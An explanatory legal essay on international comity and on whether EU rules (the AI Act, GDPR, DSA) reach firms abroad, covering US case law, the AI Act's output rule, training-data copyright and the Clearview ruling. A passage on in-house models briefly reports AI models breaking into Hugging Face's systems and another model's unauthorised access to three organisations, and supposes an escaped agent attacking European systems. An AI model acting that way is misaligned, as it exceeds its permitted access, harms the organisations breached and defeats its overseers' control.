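# International comity and objections to the extraterritorial reach of EU AI rules

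## What comity is and how courts apply it

Comity, also called international comity or the comity of nations, is the restraint or recognition that one state shows toward another's laws, acts and courts when international law does not strictly require it. A court in Ohio shows comity when it enforces a money judgment from Ontario instead of trying the case again. An American judge also shows comity by interpreting a federal statute as not applying abroad because a foreign government already regulates the conduct there. The term is used mainly in common-law countries, above all the United States. Continental European states have similar doctrines, but lawyers there do not think of them as comity. William Dodge, an American law professor, gave a historical explanation in a chapter whose abstract appeared in the International Law Reporter (2017): American lawyers followed the jurist Joseph Story,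 while Europeans followed his German contemporary Friedrich Carl von Savigny.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority over people and events into three parts. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. *Prescriptive Comity* (Childress and Silberman, 2024) takes these definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers.

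The three kinds of jurisdiction have different limits. To prescribe rules for conduct, a state needs a link to it that international law accepts, such as that the conduct took place on its territory or that one of its nationals was responsible. Under the effects doctrine, a state may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its own territory. But a state generally may not enforce its laws in another state without that state's consent. Suppose that companies meeting in London fix a price that Californians end up paying. The United States may forbid the agreement, and an American court with power over the companies may hear a suit about it. But American officials may not go to London to seize the companies' assets. The winner of the suit has to ask an English court to do that.

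Comity supplements these rules. Dodge (2015), in *International Comity in American Law*, described a core of international law surrounded by a penumbra of comity. A state may choose not to regulate something abroad even when international law permits it to, but it breaks no international obligation if it does regulate. Some areas have no core. For example, no rule of customary international law obliges a state to enforce a foreign judgment, so a court that enforces one acts from comity alone. However, the US Supreme Court observed in 1900 that a practice that began as comity may become settled law by general assent, and Dodge thinks this may have happened with some rules on the immunity of foreign states.

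### From Huber to Hilton

Comity began as a solution to a commercial problem. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, jurists treated each state's authority as absolute inside its borders and without force outside them. Taken strictly, that meant a contract valid in one country might have no legal force in the next, which was awkward for a trading nation like the Netherlands. In 1689, the Dutch jurist Ulrich Huber proposed that sovereigns will, by way of comity, let rights acquired elsewhere keep their force, so far as this does not prejudice their own power or the rights of their subjects.

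Lord Mansfield brought Huber's principle into English case law in the eighteenth century, and Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, built his 1834 treatise on the conflict of laws around it. Story compared comity to an imperfect obligation such as charity, because the duty is real but each nation judges for itself when it applies.

The most quoted American statement on comity comes from *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether to enforce a French judgment. The Court placed comity somewhere between absolute obligation and mere courtesy. It described comity as the recognition a nation gives to another's legislative, executive or judicial acts, with regard to international duty, convenience and the rights of its own people. It said a foreign judgment deserved effect if a competent court had given it after a full and fair trial, without prejudice or fraud.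 The Court still refused to enforce the French judgment, because French courts would not have given conclusive effect to an American one. On the same day it enforced a Canadian judgment, because Canada did honour American judgments.

Dodge counted more than 470 later quotations of the *Hilton* passage but found it a poor definition because it covers only recognition. By 1909 American courts were also using comity for restraint. That year Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to apply the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, to conduct in another country, partly because doing so would interfere with another sovereign's authority, contrary to the comity of nations. International law had by then loosened its strictly territorial view of jurisdiction, and comity replaced some of the limits that view had imposed. The justification for comity also changed, because convenience to merchants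 explains why a court should honour a foreign contract but not why it should turn away an injured plaintiff. Judges began to speak of respect for foreign sovereignty and of friendly relations.

### The types of comity

Dodge's own definition, which covers both uses, is that comity is deference to foreign government actors that international law does not require but domestic law has incorporated. He arrived at it by reading all 637 Supreme Court cases that contained the word "comity", of which a little over a hundred concerned other countries. He then sorted the doctrines by whom the court defers to and by whether it recognises something foreign or restrains something domestic.

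| Deference to | Recognition | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign lawmakers (prescriptive comity) | Applying foreign law to a dispute; treating a foreign government's official acts on its own soil as valid | Presuming that statutes stop at the border; excusing conduct that foreign law compelled |
| Foreign courts (adjudicative comity) | Enforcing foreign judgments; helping foreign courts obtain evidence | Dismissing a case that belongs in a foreign court; reluctance to forbid a party to sue abroad |
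| Foreign states as parties (sovereign party comity) | Letting a foreign government sue | Immunity of a foreign government from suit |

The categories of comity overlap, since a judge who applies foreign law is also declining to apply domestic law. But they separate questions that the word "comity" can confuse. How far a statute reaches is a question of prescriptive comity, and answering it does not settle whether a foreign court should help enforce a judgment under that statute, which is a question of adjudicative comity. Courts also consider comity in disputes over evidence held abroad, where they weigh the interests of both states.

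### Balancing interests

American courts developed their tests for prescriptive comity mostly in antitrust cases. The Sherman Act has no clear geographic limit, and from the 1920s courts applied it to foreign conduct because of that conduct's effects in the United States. By the 1970s some judges thought that a test based only on effects covered too much foreign conduct.

*Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976) is the founding case of the balancing approach. The plaintiffs alleged that the bank and others had conspired to keep their subsidiaries from milling lumber in Honduras, so as to monopolise Honduran lumber exports to the United States. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, held that a judge could find sufficient effects and a violation and still decline the case. The judge was to weigh seven things:

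- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy;
- the nationality and location of the parties;
- how far enforcement by either state would achieve compliance;
- the significance of effects in the United States compared with effects elsewhere;
- whether the defendants meant to harm or affect American commerce;
- whether they could foresee that effect;
- the importance of conduct in the United States compared with conduct abroad.

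Three years later the Third Circuit expanded the list to ten factors in *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979), in which one New Jersey maker of vinyl flooring accused another of obtaining foreign patents by fraud. The factors included reciprocity, remedies available elsewhere and the possible effect on foreign relations. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had dismissed it without the record needed to weigh them. Judge Arlin Adams agreed with the outcome but objected to the method. He thought comity became significant only when foreign law required conduct that the Sherman Act forbade.

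The American Law Institute adopted the balancing approach in section 403 of its Third Restatement (1987). Under that section, a state with a valid basis for jurisdiction, such as effects in its territory, could not apply its law where doing so would be unreasonable. The section listed eight factors for judging reasonableness, including the activity's link to the regulating state's territory, the ties to that state of the regulated person and the people the rule protects, the importance of the rule, justified expectations, another state's interest in regulating, and the likelihood of conflict. If two states could both reasonably regulate but their rules conflicted, the state with the clearly weaker interest should defer.

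### Hartford Fire and the true conflict

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen American states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of conspiring to change the standard policy that covers businesses against liability claims. The old policy covered any accident that happened during its term, however late the claim arrived. The defendants wanted to pay only for claims made during the term, and to drop cover for sudden pollution. Some of them were London reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The complaints alleged that these reinsurers agreed to withhold cover to force American insurers to accept the new terms, and that pollution cover became almost unavailable in California as a result.

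The London defendants conceded that the Sherman Act could reach them but argued that American courts should decline jurisdiction out of comity. The British government filed a brief in support. They said that Parliament had set up a comprehensive regime for the London reinsurance market and that the alleged conduct was perfectly consistent with it.

The reinsurers lost by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, saw only one substantial question, whether there was a true conflict between the two countries' laws, meaning that obeying one would break the other. He found no conflict because British law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it, so they could have complied with both. On this view, a foreign state's strong policy of permitting or even encouraging the conduct made no difference. Souter left open whether a court could ever decline a Sherman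 Act case for reasons of comity, since even if it could, this case would not justify doing so.

Under a balancing test, the reinsurers had a real chance of getting the claims against them dismissed. The trial judge applied the seven *Timberlane* factors and did dismiss those claims, because of the conflict with English law and policy. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reversed. It thought that British policy favored dismissal, but that nationality, foreseeability, purpose, the size of the effects and the likelihood of compliance all favored hearing the case.

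Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, reweighed the section 403 factors and sided with the reinsurers. The activity took place mainly in the United Kingdom, the defendants were British, and Britain had a strong interest in regulating them. He considered the American interest slight because Congress had largely left insurance regulation to the states. He called the majority's view of what counted as a conflict a "breathtakingly broad proposition" that would bring American law into conflict with that of the country's closest trading partners.

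Scalia's count of the section 403 factors does not hold up well. Thirty years later, a lawyer who had worked on the case as a clerk to Justice Harry Blackmun, who was in the majority, reviewed it in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. The first factor covers where the activity happens *or* where it has substantial effects, and Scalia quoted only the first half. The second covers ties to the regulated person *or* to those whom the rule protects, and again he quoted only the half that favoured Britain. When the omitted halves are included, the factors are much more evenly balanced.

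Balancing would not have guaranteed the reinsurers a win, but it would have given weight to a government's decision to leave conduct free or supervise it lightly. Such a decision carries no weight under the true-conflict test, which considers only whether foreign law commands the conduct.

### Empagran and the turn to reading statutes

Scalia dissented, but one of his points has lasted. The majority had asked whether a court should decline to hear a case, which Scalia thought was the wrong question. He used the term "prescriptive comity" for the respect that legislatures show each other by limiting the reach of their laws, and he argued that judges should assume this respect when deciding what a statute covers.

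The Court adopted this view in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Foreign buyers of vitamins had sued over a worldwide price-fixing cartel, and the case depended on a 1982 amendment that limited the Sherman Act's application to foreign trade. The Court said it reads ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with the sovereign authority of other nations, and it concluded that the Act did not cover a claim based solely on foreign harm that was independent of any harm in the United States. It noted that nations may agree that price-fixing is wrong and still differ sharply over remedies. One side had proposed that judges assess comity case by case, as in *Mannington Mills*, but the Court rejected this approach as "too complex to prove workable".

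Outside antitrust, the Court had already returned to a blunter rule, the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In 1991 it relied on this presumption to hold that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American working in Saudi Arabia. Congress promptly extended the ban to Americans employed abroad, with an exemption that matches the true-conflict test by applying where compliance would break the law of the country in which they work.

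The Fourth Restatement (2018) follows the Court. Section 403 of the Third Restatement had presented reasonableness as a duty under international law, a position that the State Department's Legal Adviser, among others, disputed. The Fourth Restatement found that state practice does not support a duty to balance case by case. Its section 405, "Reasonableness in Interpretation", is a principle of American domestic law under which courts *may* read further limits into a statute as a matter of prescriptive comity. Courts use section 405 to decide what a provision means, whereas section 403 had them weigh eight factors on the facts of each case, so that the same statute might reach one foreign firm and spare another. Because section 405 applies only where there is some ambiguity, it offers little to a foreign firm when the legislature has spelled out the reach it wants.

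Courts still use balancing in one narrow area, as the *Vitamin C* litigation shows. American buyers sued Chinese producers, who did not deny fixing export prices but said Chinese law required it. China's commerce ministry told the court the same. A jury found for the buyers, with damages of about $147 million, but the Second Circuit dismissed the case on comity grounds. The Supreme Court sent it back in 2018, ruling that a foreign government's account of its own law deserves respectful consideration but does not bind an American court. In 2021 the Second Circuit still found a true conflict, weighed five factors condensed from *Mannington Mills*, and dismissed the case again. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Childress and Silberman consider the ruling hard to reconcile with *Empagran*. The Transnational Litigation Blog calls it a misreading of *Hartford Fire*, which in its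 view supports only a narrow defence of foreign compulsion. A defendant using that defence has to show that it faced severe sanctions at home and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, and the Chinese producers had shown neither.

### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint about comity is that it is vague. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, called it a "misleading word" in 1918 because it suggested a discretion without principles, and the legal scholar Michael Ramsey has proposed dropping the term. Dodge replies that most comity doctrines are in fact rules. Any government that the United States recognises and is not at war with may sue in US courts, and a statute lists the exceptions to foreign states' immunity. Open-ended weighing dominates only where courts restrain their own jurisdiction, for instance when deciding whether to dismiss a case in favour of a foreign court.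 This is a good answer as far as it goes, but fixed rules have a drawback for foreign governments. They are predictable partly because judges no longer ask how much the case at hand matters to the other state.

Others object that judges should not weigh foreign policy. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the executive branch understands better than any court what other states will reciprocate and when they will retaliate. Dodge answers that a government that could decide individual cases would compromise the independence of the courts, and would also have to disappoint foreign governments itself. Congress had that experience in mind when it passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, one of whose main purposes was to move immunity decisions from the executive to the courts. Concern about judges' competence may also be exaggerated. Clopton (2016), in *Judging Foreign States*,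 points out that American courts routinely pass judgment on foreign laws, judgments and legal systems in cases that attract little attention.

The objection that courts favor the home forum is harder to answer. Judge Malcolm Wilkey reviewed the balancing cases in 1984 and found none in which a court had given up jurisdiction where the American interest was more than minimal. "When push comes to shove," he wrote, "the domestic forum is rarely unseated." Dodge takes this as an argument for rules, which oblige a court to defer even when it would rather not. *Vitamin C* is a later counterexample, since American buyers lost a large verdict there, but that result required a foreign government willing to tell the court that its own law had compelled the cartel. The true-conflict test is a clear rule, but it still favors the home forum, because the forum's law prevails whenever a firm can obey both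 laws.

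## How the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA reach firms outside the EU

Comity objections to EU technology law mainly concern three statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties for online platforms and other intermediaries, and the AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who make or use artificial intelligence. Each expressly covers firms in other countries, so a principle like section 405, which requires an ambiguous statute, would be of little help to objectors. They therefore have to argue that the EU should have written these provisions more narrowly or should apply them with restraint. How persuasive that argument is depends on how closely the firm is linked to the EU.

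### Supplying the EU market

A sale in the EU is the closest link between a foreign firm and EU rules. Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service there, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that these geographic triggers did not change. A provider can supply the EU market without shipping anything or having an office there. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market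 when customers in the EU can first reach it through a web page, an app store or an interface for other software.

The comity objection is that these duties apply to work done abroad. A company in Austin has to test and document its product there to comply with EU rules, although Congress has chosen not to require this. The EU replies that it treats toys and medical devices the same way: companies may make them as they like, but any they sell in the EU must meet its standards.

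The EU's Court of Justice accepted a bolder version of this reply in the *Air Transport Association* case (C-366/10, 2011). The EU had required airlines to surrender allowances for the emissions of every flight that used an EU airport, including those produced over the Atlantic and the United States. American airlines argued that this regulated foreign airspace. The Court held that an aircraft on the ground in a member state is fully subject to EU law, and that the EU may set conditions for using its airports even if part of the pollution arises elsewhere. The airlines had more success in politics. In 2012 Congress authorised the Secretary of Transportation to forbid them to take part in the scheme, which showed how a legislature can create a true conflict where none existed. The EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

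In 2014 the legal scholar Joanne Scott named this technique "territorial extension". The regulated person or activity has a relevant territorial link with the regulating state, but the regulator also takes account of conduct abroad. She called a measure extraterritorial only if it binds people who have no such link. In her account, the EU often uses territorial extension and very rarely adopts extraterritorial rules. The distinction is useful for deciding whether the EU *may* make a rule, but less useful for deciding whether it should hold back, because a rule based on a real link with the EU can still impose a heavy burden abroad.

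The AI Act does limit its reach in one provision, Article 2(4), which exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights. This is prescriptive comity in Scalia's sense, but private firms get no comparable exemption.

### Offering services and monitoring people

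The GDPR can bind a firm that has sold nothing in the EU. Article 3(2) covers a company without an EU establishment if it processes the data of people in the EU to offer them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitor their behaviour there. For offers, the firm must envisage serving people in the EU, which pricing in euros can indicate. Under recital 23, having a website that is accessible from the EU is not enough.

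The GDPR's rule on offers is fairly easy to defend, since a firm can avoid it by not seeking European customers. The rule on monitoring is harder to defend because its text does not require a firm to seek out Europeans. An American company that profiles everyone it finds online can therefore come under EU law even if it has no European customers. European regulators relied on this rule against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. They answer the comity objection by saying that the people and behaviour observed are in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which includes national privacy regulators, also reads "monitoring" to imply a specific purpose for collecting and reusing the data, which excludes some accidental collection.

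The DSA applies to intermediary services offered to users in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). Article 3 requires such an offer to have a "substantial connection" with the EU, which can come from an establishment there, from targeting one or more member states, or from having a significant number of users there relative to the population. As with the GDPR, a site is not covered just because people in the EU can open it. However, a foreign forum that became popular enough in Denmark would be covered even if it had never targeted users there.

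American critics object that a platform adapting to the DSA may change what Americans can read. Article 9 partly addresses this by limiting the territorial scope of orders to act against illegal content to what is strictly necessary. Under recital 36, authorities that want a wider effect should take "the interests of international comity" into account. But these safeguards apply to orders about particular content and do not stop a platform from voluntarily changing its rules worldwide.

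### The effects doctrine in EU law

Basing jurisdiction on users or data subjects in the EU is close to the effects doctrine, which EU courts developed in competition cases. The Commission blocked a merger of the South African platinum businesses of Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one. The mines were in South Africa, whose competition authority had raised no concerns. In *Gencor* (1999), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban, holding that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules when a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The court also saw no conflict with South African policy, because South Africa had allowed the merger but not required it. The reasoning is the same as in *Hartford Fire*, where permission under foreign law also did not prevent the court from applying domestic law.

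In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice adopted the effects test, under which EU law can reach conduct abroad if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Intel had paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops containing chips from its rival AMD. It argued that these dealings took place in Asia and had little effect in Europe. The Court replied that probable effects are enough, and that it had to judge the conduct as a whole because the Lenovo deals were part of a strategy to keep laptops with AMD chips off the market worldwide, including in Europe. A small effect may therefore count when it is part of a larger plan, but the three conditions still apply.

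### The output rule

Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers and deployers (those who use an AI system professionally) in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act does not define "used", sets no minimum level of use and does not require the firm to seek European customers. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, gives an extreme example in which a single piece of content generated in the United States, India or China and shared on social media in the EU could bring the original provider under the Act.

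Recital 22 is narrower than Article 2 because it applies the rule only to output "intended to be used" in the EU. Recitals explain an EU law but are not binding, so the word "intended" can guide a court without adding a condition to Article 2. The European Parliament had wanted the word in a binding provision, but the negotiators moved it to the recital.

In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Benedikt Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at Marburg, tries to make the AI Act's output rule workable by separating outsourcing from offshoring. In outsourcing, a company in the EU sends data abroad, a contractor there runs the AI system, and the output comes back. Recital 22 describes this case. Bartylla would apply the output rule if supplying the system itself to the EU company would have counted as placing it on the EU market. The foreign contractor has weak grounds for objecting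 on the basis of comity here, because without the rule an EU company could escape the Act by using a server outside the EU.

In offshoring, a foreign business uses AI at home for its own purposes, and the consequences reach someone in the EU. Bartylla rejects the intuitive answer that the Act applies whenever a person in the EU is at risk. He proposes a test in three parts:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. A system that cools a server farm in Canada is outside the Act even if Europeans depend on the servers.
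2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses similar risks, the geographic scope of that law decides. For credit ratings this can be banking law, for hiring anti-discrimination law, and for much else the GDPR.
3. Only where neither of these helps does the location of the affected person decide. Chatbots and deepfakes fall here, as does AI used in arbitration.

His main argument for the second part is that legislators have already worked out these limits. EU banking rules, for example, exclude a foreign bank whose European customer approached it first, and nothing suggests that the AI Act was meant to undo that. He also argues from the drafting history that a person's location was not meant to trigger the Act by itself, because Parliament added "affected persons" in the EU to its scope only for systems already supplied there.

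The second part is the most valuable for comity because it brings in restraint that the EU has already accepted elsewhere. Bartylla admits that the third is still very broad. He doubts that requiring intent would narrow it much, since most deployers know when they are using an output in the EU.

The AI Act applies when someone uses an AI system's output in the EU, but most of the duties fall on the provider that built the system. Bartylla argues that the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the EU, for example by building warnings into the system.

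The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set some limits on how far the duties to disclose chatbots and to mark or label AI-generated content apply to firms outside the EU. Under the guidelines, if a provider's system is not on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger those duties. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will use the output, but not if the content reaches them through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

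However, the same guidelines treat posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as authorising its distribution in the EU. The GDPR and the DSA do not apply to a website merely because Europeans can open it. On the guidelines' reading, a political consultant in Ohio who posts a deepfake about a local election would have to label it under EU law, which seems hard to justify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they leave unclear what counts as "unauthorised". Slaughter and May note that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems suggests that a ban in the terms of use may be insufficient. If so, Bartylla's warnings might be insufficient too.

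The law firm Mayer Brown argued in November 2025 that incidental contact with the EU is too weak a link to justify regulation. No court has ruled on this argument, but EU cases lend it some support. A single image that incidentally reaches a phone in the EU is hardly the substantial effect that *Gencor* and *Intel* require, and Scott's concept of territorial extension also presupposes a relevant territorial link. The Court of Justice could avoid the problem by reading "used in the Union" to require a foreseeable and more than trivial use, since it said in *Air Transport Association* that EU legislation must be interpreted in the light of international law. The outcome would resemble what an American court does under section 405, although the EU court would be applying a limit it considers binding.

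### One hiring tool, two customers

If a firm in Texas develops software that ranks job applicants by their CVs and sells it to an employer in Lyon, Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to the firm because it is a provider that has placed an AI system on the EU market. The employer is a deployer in the EU. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that a tool may qualify even if a human makes the final decision, as long as its output heavily influences who advances. If the software is high-risk, the firm will have to manage risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

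Suppose the firm sells only to an employer in Austin, which runs the tool there on applicants in France. The Act could then apply only through the output rule, and much depends on where the job is. If the job is in Lyon, EU anti-discrimination law covers the hiring decision, so the output is used in the EU under the second part of Bartylla's test. If the job is in Austin, that law probably does not apply. The GDPR probably does not apply either if the employer has no EU office, since screening CVs is not an offer of goods or services and is hard to describe as monitoring behaviour. The Act would then not apply under Bartylla's test, but it would apply under a test based on the affected person.

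If the rule applies, it also applies to the Texas developer, which has sold nothing to Europe. The developer could argue that, because of a drafting flaw, it is not a provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and it defines both acts by reference to the EU, where the developer has done neither. The Commission takes the opposite view in its guidelines. A court would probably agree with the Commission, because a literal reading of the definition would leave the output rule with no effect on the providers it was written for.

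US federal employment statutes do not stop an employer or a developer from documenting a tool, testing it for bias or having a person supervise it to comply with the AI Act. The nearest thing to a conflict is a clause added to the Civil Rights Act in 1991, which bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer that reduced bias by adjusting scores in this way could expose an American customer to liability. But the AI Act requires suitable measures against bias without prescribing score adjustment, so the developer can use better training data or drop a misleading criterion instead.

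Under the true-conflict test, comity is therefore no obstacle for either customer. The balancing test in section 403 could lead to different results for the two sales, because the customer, the applicants and the job are all in France in the Lyon sale, while the Austin sale is for a job in Austin and only the applicant is outside Texas.

### Training data copied abroad

Recital 106 raises the problem for general-purpose models, which the output rule does not cover. Under EU copyright law, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting those opt-outs. The recital adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that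 no provider gains an advantage in the EU by copying under laxer rules elsewhere.

The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais disputes this in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. He argues that recitals cannot create duties and that this one goes further than the article it is supposed to explain. Copyright is also territorial. The law of the place where the copying happens decides whether it is lawful, so a company that copied books in California and later offered the model in Paris has not infringed EU copyright. He thinks it would be odd to punish a provider for not complying with EU copyright law when it had respected the copyright law that applied to it.

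Defenders of the recital see it as one more condition of market entry. The scholar Eleonora Rosati argues that copying essential to a model is part of a single process that ends in the EU, so EU law may govern the whole process. Quintais answers that EU copyright law and the AI Act both treat training a model and marketing it as separate acts. He accepts that EU law applies if some of the copying has a clear link to EU territory, such as when a company scrapes European websites.

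Quintais has the stronger argument about copyright infringement. His case against the Act itself is weaker, because the airlines also complained about conduct that took place mostly outside the EU, and they lost. The comity objection is more serious here than for ordinary product rules, because American fair-use doctrine may allow copying that a European author has opted out of, and the EU would be penalizing something American law permits. But fair use does not require anyone to copy, so again there is no true conflict.

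Quintais prefers what he calls voluntary extraterritoriality, in which providers promise in a code of practice to respect copyright opt-outs wherever they train their models. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the resulting code. A company that signs has weak grounds to object later, but its signature does not settle the comity question. Comity is owed to governments, and a company cannot waive the United States' interest in the limits of copyright.

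### Models used only inside a company

The link to the EU is weakest when a developer never supplies its model to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Starting from this incident, Eliška Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the AI Act.

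A general-purpose model comes under the AI Act when its provider places it on the EU market, and a model that only staff in San Francisco use does not obviously meet that condition. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. But Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads that exclusion as ending with any deployment, including internal deployment, though it concedes that general-purpose models remain uncertain. Bird & Bird report that the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that writes code for a chatbot sold in Europe might therefore qualify, while one that runs experiments for its own developers probably would not.

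Comity is a serious objection to the widest of these readings. On that reading, the Act would regulate how an American company does research in America, even if neither the model nor its output reached anyone in the EU. A defence would have to rest on effects in the EU, such as an attack by an escaped agent on European systems. The effects doctrine might support a rule about such attacks, but Article 2 does not apply the Act on the basis of harm alone.

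The AI Act's reach now matters in practice because the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to request information, demand access to a model, require measures against risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's notice, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical dialogue with providers as the tool of first choice. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that more than 30 companies received one.

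Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed the requests. In October she said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked requests to the two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and the Commission declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU, as Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

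The measures reported so far against non-EU firms have been requests for information, a mild use of these powers. Stronger measures would work well against a model on the EU market, because the Commission can order its withdrawal from that market without help from an American court. They would do little about a model kept inside the company, because there would be nothing in the EU to withdraw. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on fines and on whatever else the company sells or owns in Europe.

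## How comity objections to EU rules have fared in court

A firm that objects to EU law on comity grounds may ask a court to read the law more narrowly, to confine an order to European users, or to refuse to help collect a fine. Courts have been least willing to read the law more narrowly. The fullest judgment on that request comes from Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU.

### Narrowing a law: the Clearview case

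Clearview AI, a Delaware company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet and converts each face into numbers that software can compare. Its database holds tens of billions of images. A police force or security agency uploads a picture, and the system returns the closest matches with links to their sources. British clients ran 721 searches during a trial of the service that ended in March 2020. Afterwards, Clearview served clients in the United States and other countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

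In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 for breaches of the GDPR and its UK version. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that the law's territorial test was met because Clearview's work related to monitoring people in the UK. But it found that the processing fell outside the law's subject matter because Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. According to Daily Research News Online, the judge reasoned that one government cannot bind or control another.

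In October 2025, a three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Clearview relied on Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR, which excludes processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". Its barrister, Anya Proops, argued that the EU has no power to legislate for foreign states. She said that when a foreign police force runs a search, Clearview's processing and its client's merge into one operation. Regulating Clearview would therefore, she argued, regulate the state "by the back door", because it would change a tool the state uses.

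The panel read the exclusion as dealing only with the division of powers between the EU and its members. Both sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the panel thought it would be strange for the club's rules to include a provision about non-members. It also held that this reading did not offend comity, because international law already places foreign states outside the GDPR.

The judges also rejected the idea that Clearview's activities merged with those of its clients. Clearview collects and indexes faces long before any client uploads a picture, and during a search Clearview and the client carry out separate tasks one after the other. Their activities were no more merged than those of any two parties who exchange electronic data.

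The remaining issue was a foreign state's immunity, which can protect its servants and agents, including private companies. Clearview did not claim to be either. It had stressed its independence from its clients to support its argument that it had no part in any monitoring they did. The Upper Tribunal knew of no authority extending any principle of comity to a company that sells services to a state independently and on commercial terms.

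Clearview could still argue that the EU had chosen to limit the reach of its law more than international law required, which is comity in the strict sense. The panel found no sign of such a choice in the GDPR. Proops cited British cases holding that courts should read statutes consistently with the comity of nations where the language permits, and should presume that Parliament does not intend to govern foreigners abroad. The panel accepted these principles but found that they helped little, because Article 3(2) expressly applies to companies abroad. It also refused to hold that a law that expressly applies abroad must have the narrowest possible reach.

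This last step is the most open to question, because Article 3(2) clearly applies to some foreign companies but does not clearly apply to Clearview. The panel had to decide that "monitoring" includes automated collection and sorting for later profiling, with no human watching, and that processing can be "related to" monitoring that someone else carries out. In *Empagran*, the US Supreme Court used comity to choose the narrower reading of a statute whose reach abroad was similarly unclear. The British judges, however, saw almost no role for comity once the legislature had expressly extended the law abroad. Clearview had also argued that imposing the whole GDPR on a company with minimal activity was disproportionate, and the judges said proportionality could still matter later, when a tribunal reviews the fine.

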